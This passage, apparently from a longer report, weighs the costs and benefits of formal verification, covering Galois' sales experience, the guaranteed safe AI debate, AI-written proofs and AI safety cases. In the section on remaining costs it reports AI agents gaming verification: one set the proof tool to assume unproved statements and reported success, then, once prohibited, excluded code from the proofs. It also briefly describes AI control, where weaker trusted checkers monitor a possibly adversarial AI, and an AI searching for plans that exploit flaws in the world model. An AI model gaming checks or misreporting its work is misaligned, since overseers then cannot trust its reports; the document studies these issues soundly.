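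Dropping a requirement can be a good decision. A property that prevents $1 million of harm and has a 90% chance of being proved is a better investment than one that prevents $2 million and has a 30% chance, if both cost the same to attempt. The danger is that engineers weaken the property without anyone reducing the estimate of the harm it prevents.

These counts show how many people raised a subject in conversation, not how often anyone compared two properties before choosing one. People also tend to remember their decisions as more deliberate than they were. The present evidence suggests that benefit guides engineers' choice of which software to verify, while convenience strongly influences which of its properties they check.

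### Results before the end of the project

Cost gives companies that pay for verification a further reason to prefer modest properties. Galois is a contract research company that carries out proofs for government and industry (Dodds, 2024, *Proofs in the Wild*). Its *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* describes many sales calls, most of which ended without a project because the likely benefits didn't justify the cost.

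In a typical proof, engineers write definitions, then prove minor results, then prove the main theorem, and the client has little to show for the money until that last step. Clients often ask what they could get for a small sum in a few months, and the answer may be a set of definitions. Testing is easier to sell because a few tests usually find a few bugs, and more tests find more. Galois therefore recommends starting with a small project that finds some bugs or gives confidence in one component, and using its success to justify a larger one.

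The timing of benefits matters even to a patient client, because projects get cancelled. Suppose two projects each have four stages costing $100,000 per stage, and each brings a total benefit of $600,000 if completed. After each of the first three stages, there is a 20% chance that the company stops the work. If all the benefit comes at the end, the expected gain is $12,000. If a quarter of the benefit comes with each stage, the expected gain is about $148,000. Unit proofs bring benefits throughout a project, since each one either exposes a defect or provides a guarantee about one unit.

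Galois sells verification work, so it has an interest in persuading clients to buy a small first project. But its main claim, that most potential projects aren't worth their cost, is more credible because it could discourage sales. The evidence still comes only from one company's experience with the clients who contacted it.

According to the same account, it is hard to predict how much work a proof will take. Galois proved part of a cryptographic library for Amazon twice, once for certain fixed key sizes and once for keys of any size. The two proofs looked almost identical, but the second took nearly as much work as the first. An analyst should therefore be wary of estimating the work for one proof from a similar one, and should try the hardest few lines first if she can identify them.

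Estimates of benefit can also miss what the client values. One maker of high-assurance systems told Galois that better security and reliability would bring no extra sales, so the company saw no reason to pay for them. It did care about compliance testing, which it needed to sell the product, and its engineers were writing huge numbers of tests by hand. For such a company, replacing some of those tests with a proof could be worth more than preventing all the failures the proof would prevent. But certification rules often require particular kinds of test, so the company should ask the certifier whether a proof would count before including any of that saving in the estimate.

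## AI systems and the disputed value of formal guarantees

In 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, asked Emil Vassev how much formal verification improves safety. Vassev was an engineer who had worked with NASA and the European Space Agency on autonomous systems. In MIRI's *Emil Vassev on Formal Verification*, Luke Muehlhauser gives the hypothetical example of a space probe that has a 70% chance of completing its mission if it is well tested and a 90% chance if it is also formally verified. He then asks Vassev for his own sense of the gain.

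Vassev answers that formal methods help engineers find safety flaws before they build the system, write better safety requirements, and generate efficient tests from those requirements. His intuition is that the three together may help to build a system with "up to 99% safety guarantee".

Vassev's 99% figure is not a measurement. He doesn't compare verified systems with unverified ones or give a figure for a system without formal methods, so the benefit of formal methods can't be calculated from it. He also doesn't say whether the figure refers to missions, hazards or something else. Even a record of real missions would be hard to interpret because, as Muehlhauser notes, engineers have to design a probe differently if they want to verify it. Some of the gain could come from the design instead of the proof.

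An upper limit on the value of formal methods helps to check the figures in the question. To raise the success rate from 70% to 90%, formal methods would have to prevent two-thirds of all failures. If software causes only a fifth of failures, it accounts for six of the 30 percentage points, so a perfect software proof could raise the success rate to 76% at most. For a $500 million probe, that is worth up to $30 million, compared with $100 million for a rise to 90%. The gain could be larger only if writing formal requirements also exposed mistakes outside the software.

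### Guaranteed safe AI

A dispute about AI centres on a similar gap between software and the physical world. "Guaranteed safe AI" is a family of proposals from a 2024 position paper by David Dalrymple and others. Each has three parts. A world model describes mathematically what would happen after any given output from the AI. A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable. A verifier checks that, according to the world model, the AI's output meets the specification, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't. For example, an AI managing a power grid would propose a plan, which would take effect only if the verifier could show that no line would overload.

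*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by one of the proposal's supporters, sets out the main objection, which is that the proofs are about a model and every model of the physical world leaves something out. One critic gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software would run as designed, but it didn't cover a short circuit, a defective transistor or the landing itself.

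The defence replies that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it over-approximates, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen. Let R be the set of outcomes that could really follow from an action, M the set that the model allows, and B the set of dangerous outcomes. The argument is:

R ⊆ M and M ∩ B = ∅, therefore R ∩ B = ∅

The symbol ⊆ means "lies entirely inside", and M ∩ B = ∅ means that M and B share no outcomes. If everything that can happen is in the model, and nothing in the model is dangerous, then nothing dangerous can happen. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be correct without predicting the exact temperature.

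The logic is sound, but the verifier proves only that M contains no dangerous outcomes. Engineers need evidence about the world to support the claim that R lies inside M. Adding outcomes to M makes the claim more likely to be true, but the verifier will then reject more safe actions. The defence gives an example from biology. Someone could show that a virus can't infect people by showing that none of its proteins can get it into a human cell, without simulating the whole body. Requiring this proof would also block some helpful gene therapies.

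Suppose an AI schedules the charging of a large battery, which is dangerous above 50 degrees. Without a check, the battery would overheat ten times a year, at a cost of $1 million each time. The verifier predicts the temperature, adds a safety margin, and rejects any plan that goes over the limit. These invented figures show the effect of the margin:

| Safety margin | Overheating the check misses | Harm prevented a year | Value of charging it rejects | Net benefit |
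|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 20% | $8.0 million | $0.5 million | $7.5 million |
| 5 degrees | 2% | $9.8 million | $1.5 million | $8.3 million |
| 10 degrees | 0.1% | $9.99 million | $6.0 million | $3.99 million |

The widest margin gives the strongest guarantee but has the lowest value.

Proponents would add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with measurements and hands control to a cautious backup system when the two differ. In one version, the verifier only has to show that the backup could still recover after the AI's next few steps, which is much easier than showing that a long plan is safe. This works if the backup has time to act and, like a safety kernel, has a safe state to return to.

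### Disagreement over the ceiling and the discounts

The two sides disagree about how much a guarantee could be worth at best (its ceiling value) and how much to discount that value. Critics argue that the most serious threats from AI involve people, living things and open environments that nobody can model well, so even a free and perfect guarantee about what engineers can model would prevent little of the harm. Defenders accept that guaranteed safe AI doesn't suit problems that depend on what individual people do, or chatbots, because natural language is too open. They recommend it for power grids, supply chains and critical software, and argue that many narrow guarantees could together prevent a lot of harm.

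The discounts cover the chance that the specification misses the harm, that the world model leaves something out, and that nobody finishes the work in time. Critics also ask how anyone would know that the machine in service is the one described in the proof. In the following invented example, AI systems are expected to cause $1 billion of harm a year:

| | Proponent | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the harm a perfect guarantee would prevent | 60% | 5% |
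| Chance that the specification is right | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Chance that the world model is sound | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Chance of finishing in time | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Expected benefit a year | $192 million | $1 million |

The estimates differ by a factor of 192. Disagreement about the ceiling accounts for a factor of 12 and disagreement about the discounts for a factor of 16, so settling only one would still leave a large gap.

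Some of these numbers can be tested with little effort. The battery's owner could compare the draft model with records of 3,000 past charging sessions. If the temperature never left the model's range, she could be 95% confident that it leaves that range in fewer than one in 1,000 sessions of the same kind.

But an AI might not choose the same kind of session. If it searches through millions of plans for the most profitable one that passes the check, it may tend to find plans for which the model is wrong. One way to limit this freedom, suggested in the defence, is to also prove that the AI's answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or decline to answer. Few practical problems have just one acceptable answer, though, and the defence includes a weaker version in which the AI has a limited choice.

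### Verification burden

The chance of finishing in time depends on how much work the proofs take. "Verification burden" is the effort of proving a program correct divided by the effort of writing it with ordinary checks. For seL4, this ratio was about five, or about nine including work on the proof tools.

One advocate of formal methods has asked researchers to publish the ratio of the cost of formally verifying a program to the cost of writing it, because some safety schemes depend on it. In "AI control", developers assume that a powerful AI may be working against them, and they check its work with weaker systems that they trust. Control researchers generally assume that these checkers have less computing power than the AI. If the AI writes a program for $100 and verifying it costs $1,000, verifying everything the AI writes would break that assumption. Designers who don't know the ratio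 may rely on proofs they can't afford or leave out proofs that would have been well worth the cost.

The advocate expects the burden to vary by a factor of 3 to 10 between problems of the same kind and by a factor of 10 to 100 between problems of different kinds, but these estimates, like Vassev's 99%, are intuitions.

Developers could instead require the untrusted AI to supply the proof with the program, since checking a proof usually takes little computing power. They would still need a specification they trust.

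### What AI has made cheaper

Like Gligor and colleagues, Kleppmann (*Prediction*, 2025) considers traditional proof too expensive for most software. He expects AI to change this, and recent measurements show that proofs have become much cheaper to write.

Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues (2025), in *VeruSAGE-Bench*, took 849 proof tasks from eight systems written in Rust, including an operating system and a memory allocator. They removed the human proofs, kept the specifications, and asked AI models to write new proofs. In 460 of the tasks, the original engineers had used lemmas, which are smaller results that help to prove a larger one. Yang and colleagues also ran these tasks without the lemmas, so that the models had to break up the problem themselves. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.5, had these results:

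| Tasks | Proved | Average cost of an attempt | Cost per completed proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 849, with any lemmas stated | 94% | $13.65 | About $15 |
| 460 without lemmas | 87% | $52 | About $60 |
| Hardest project, without lemmas | 41% | $96 | About $234 |

The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate. In one of the projects, models also completed 33 proofs that human experts had not yet finished.

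Smaller models can cut the cost further. In *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026), a specially trained small model proved 49% of a set of tasks for $0.61 each when it could correct its errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without a chance to correct its errors, proved 46% for $8.04 each. These figures include the cost of running the models but not the cost of the special training.

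*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) reports that AI agents at a German security company wrote and verified about 76,000 lines of software for tasks such as encryption and secure messaging. Three of the modules took 16 hours of human supervision and €150 of computing. For one of them, Philipp estimates that a junior developer needed about 240 hours for comparable work, whereas the agents needed six hours of supervision. That is one-fortieth of the human time, or about one-twentieth after counting review and the time spent preparing the agents' instructions. Philipp calls this single comparison illustrative. The verification also showed only that the program has no run-time errors, such as reading outside its memory, not that it computes the right result.

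The largest claimed saving comes from mathematics. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would need 132,800 hours to put a 166-page paper from OpenAI into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI did it in 17 hours. Cook's estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of a textbook, and the comparison is between hours of human labour and elapsed time, so the saving in money could be much smaller.

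None of these measurements gives the verification burden, because Yang and colleagues report the cost of the proofs but not the cost of writing the programs, and Philipp reports only the two costs combined.

Proofs are still harder to produce than code. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (October 2026) calls proof generation a central bottleneck, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that verification remains rare in production systems. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an AI coding agent completes many difficult steps alone but needs an expert to guide the overall project.

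### The cost that remains

AI can draft a specification, but somebody still has to decide whether it is right. Philipp's agents wrote most of their own specifications, and some faults survived the proofs. In one program, an agent swapped two pieces of data when calculating encryption keys. The program passed every proof because nobody had specified the order. Philipp discovered the mistake when the program couldn't read its first encrypted message from OpenSSH, a widely used tool for secure connections. In another program, the agent used a rule that was correct only for the smallest version of an encryption method. Published test data for the larger versions revealed the error.

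The agents also cheated. When one couldn't prove some statements, it set the proof tool to assume them and reported success. Philipp found this during review and prohibited it, but the agent then cheated in another way, by excluding pieces of code from the proof. He couldn't ban all exclusions, because some code, such as the code that handles network connections, has to be left out.

Philipp could compare the specifications with published standards and had independent programs to test against. Engineers usually have neither when they specify how a new product should behave. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) suggests that AI may never be able to take over this work, because knowing what people want may require being a person, but acknowledges that this is uncertain.

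The cost of writing and reviewing a specification limits how much an owner gains from cheaper proofs. In the warehouse example, the company dropped the property "never raise the forks while turning" because the proof would cost $1.5 million and could save only $0.9 million. If a fifth of that cost is for the specification and AI makes the rest 20 times cheaper, the total falls to $360,000. The proof is then worth attempting if its chance of success is above 40%. Even if AI wrote the proof for free, the specification would cost $300,000.

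Cheaper proofs also change which pilot the company should run first. On the same assumptions, the cost of proving that the trucks never enter an occupied zone falls from $5 million to $1.2 million. Learning in advance whether that proof is feasible is then worth up to $480,000, down from $2.0 million, because a failed attempt wastes less money. If there is a one in ten chance that the specification is wrong, which would make the guarantee worthless, a review that would find and correct the mistake is worth up to $702,000. Because this is more than the feasibility pilot is worth, the company should now fund the specification review first.

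### Narrow and broad properties

Vassev says that engineers can formalize any property they can measure, quantify or express as a function of the system. They can't yet formalize ethics, feelings or cultural differences. When Muehlhauser asks about a self-driving car that never injures a pedestrian, Vassev proposes to list the dangerous situations and write a rule for each, such as slowing to 20 mph near a school. The table applies this to properties of different breadth:

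| Property | Can engineers state it exactly? | What a proof would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A program never reads outside its memory | Yes | Faults in the compiler or hardware |
| A program calculates encryption keys as the standard requires | Yes | Whether the standard is secure |
| A car slows to 20 mph when it detects a school | Yes | Whether it detects every school, and whether 20 mph is slow enough |
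| A car never injures a pedestrian | Only within a model of the road | Whether the model includes everything that pedestrians do |
| A chatbot never misinforms anyone | No | There is nothing yet to prove |

The properties at the bottom usually have much higher ceiling values because they describe the harm itself, but those at the top need smaller discounts. AI has mostly made it easier to prove properties near the top, so this progress is weak evidence that anyone will soon prove those near the bottom. Still, a narrow guarantee can prevent a lot of harm if it covers software that an AI system has to pass through, such as a program that isolates the AI from the internet.

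### What AI safety cases could take from older industries

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) divides the engineering of critical systems into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, write the system's requirements, analyse the hazards, write safety requirements, check that those requirements deal with the hazards, specify how the system works, verify it, and make the overall safety case. Guaranteed safe AI explicitly addresses only three of these steps: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system. Bloomfield and Rushby consider analysing the hazards, checking the safety requirements and making the overall case to be the steps that are hardest and most likely to fail.

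The dispute over formal guarantees for AI draws partly on the record of modern aircraft. No aircraft accident has resulted from a failure of verification, and investigators have traced all failures to requirements that didn't address the hazards. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not addressed the danger of a single faulty sensor. Because the industry already spends heavily on verification, this record doesn't show that verification has little value. AI developers have no comparable record, so the same pattern may not hold for AI.

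Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) call guaranteed safe AI "speculative" in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They believe that nobody understands the inside of a machine-learning system well enough to show that it is free of faults, so they would put simpler, well-verified guards around it. This resembles a safety kernel, but a guard often needs AI itself. For example, a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles has to recognise those vehicles. They therefore propose layers, in which a simpler or different system checks each guard and the last layer is conventional software.

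Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, also doubt that formal methods can cope with general-purpose neural networks. Their main criticism is that safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, leave out much of what makes safety cases useful elsewhere. A developer typically tests a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found no dangerous behaviour, whereas aircraft engineers base their safety argument on decisions made throughout the design, with tests as only part of the evidence.

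Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model. Developers would keep a log of hazards, try to eliminate each one, reduce the risk from those they can't eliminate, and record who accepted the remaining risk. For example, they might remove information about weapons from the training data, then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add another safeguard for requests that get through. This process would give an analyst several points at which to compare the value of a proof with that of cheaper measures.

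The list of hazards depends on what counts as harm. One influential framework for AI safety cases covers only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when it could do that much damage. Such a threshold can badly distort a ceiling value, because 2,000 accidents at $1 million each would be excluded even though together they cost as much as one $2 billion disaster.

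Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of human extinction would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible chance of it would dominate a risk assessment. They suggest that the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule eases this problem. The rule excuses a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. But no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the rule would require every measure that reduced the risk at all.

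A developer with a limited budget can avoid putting a price on extinction by comparing how much each measure reduces its probability. If a $10 million proof reduces the probability by 0.01 percentage points and a $10 million guard reduces it by 0.05 percentage points, the guard is the better purchase regardless of how much preventing extinction is worth. Both reductions would be guesses, but the developer would only need to judge which is larger.
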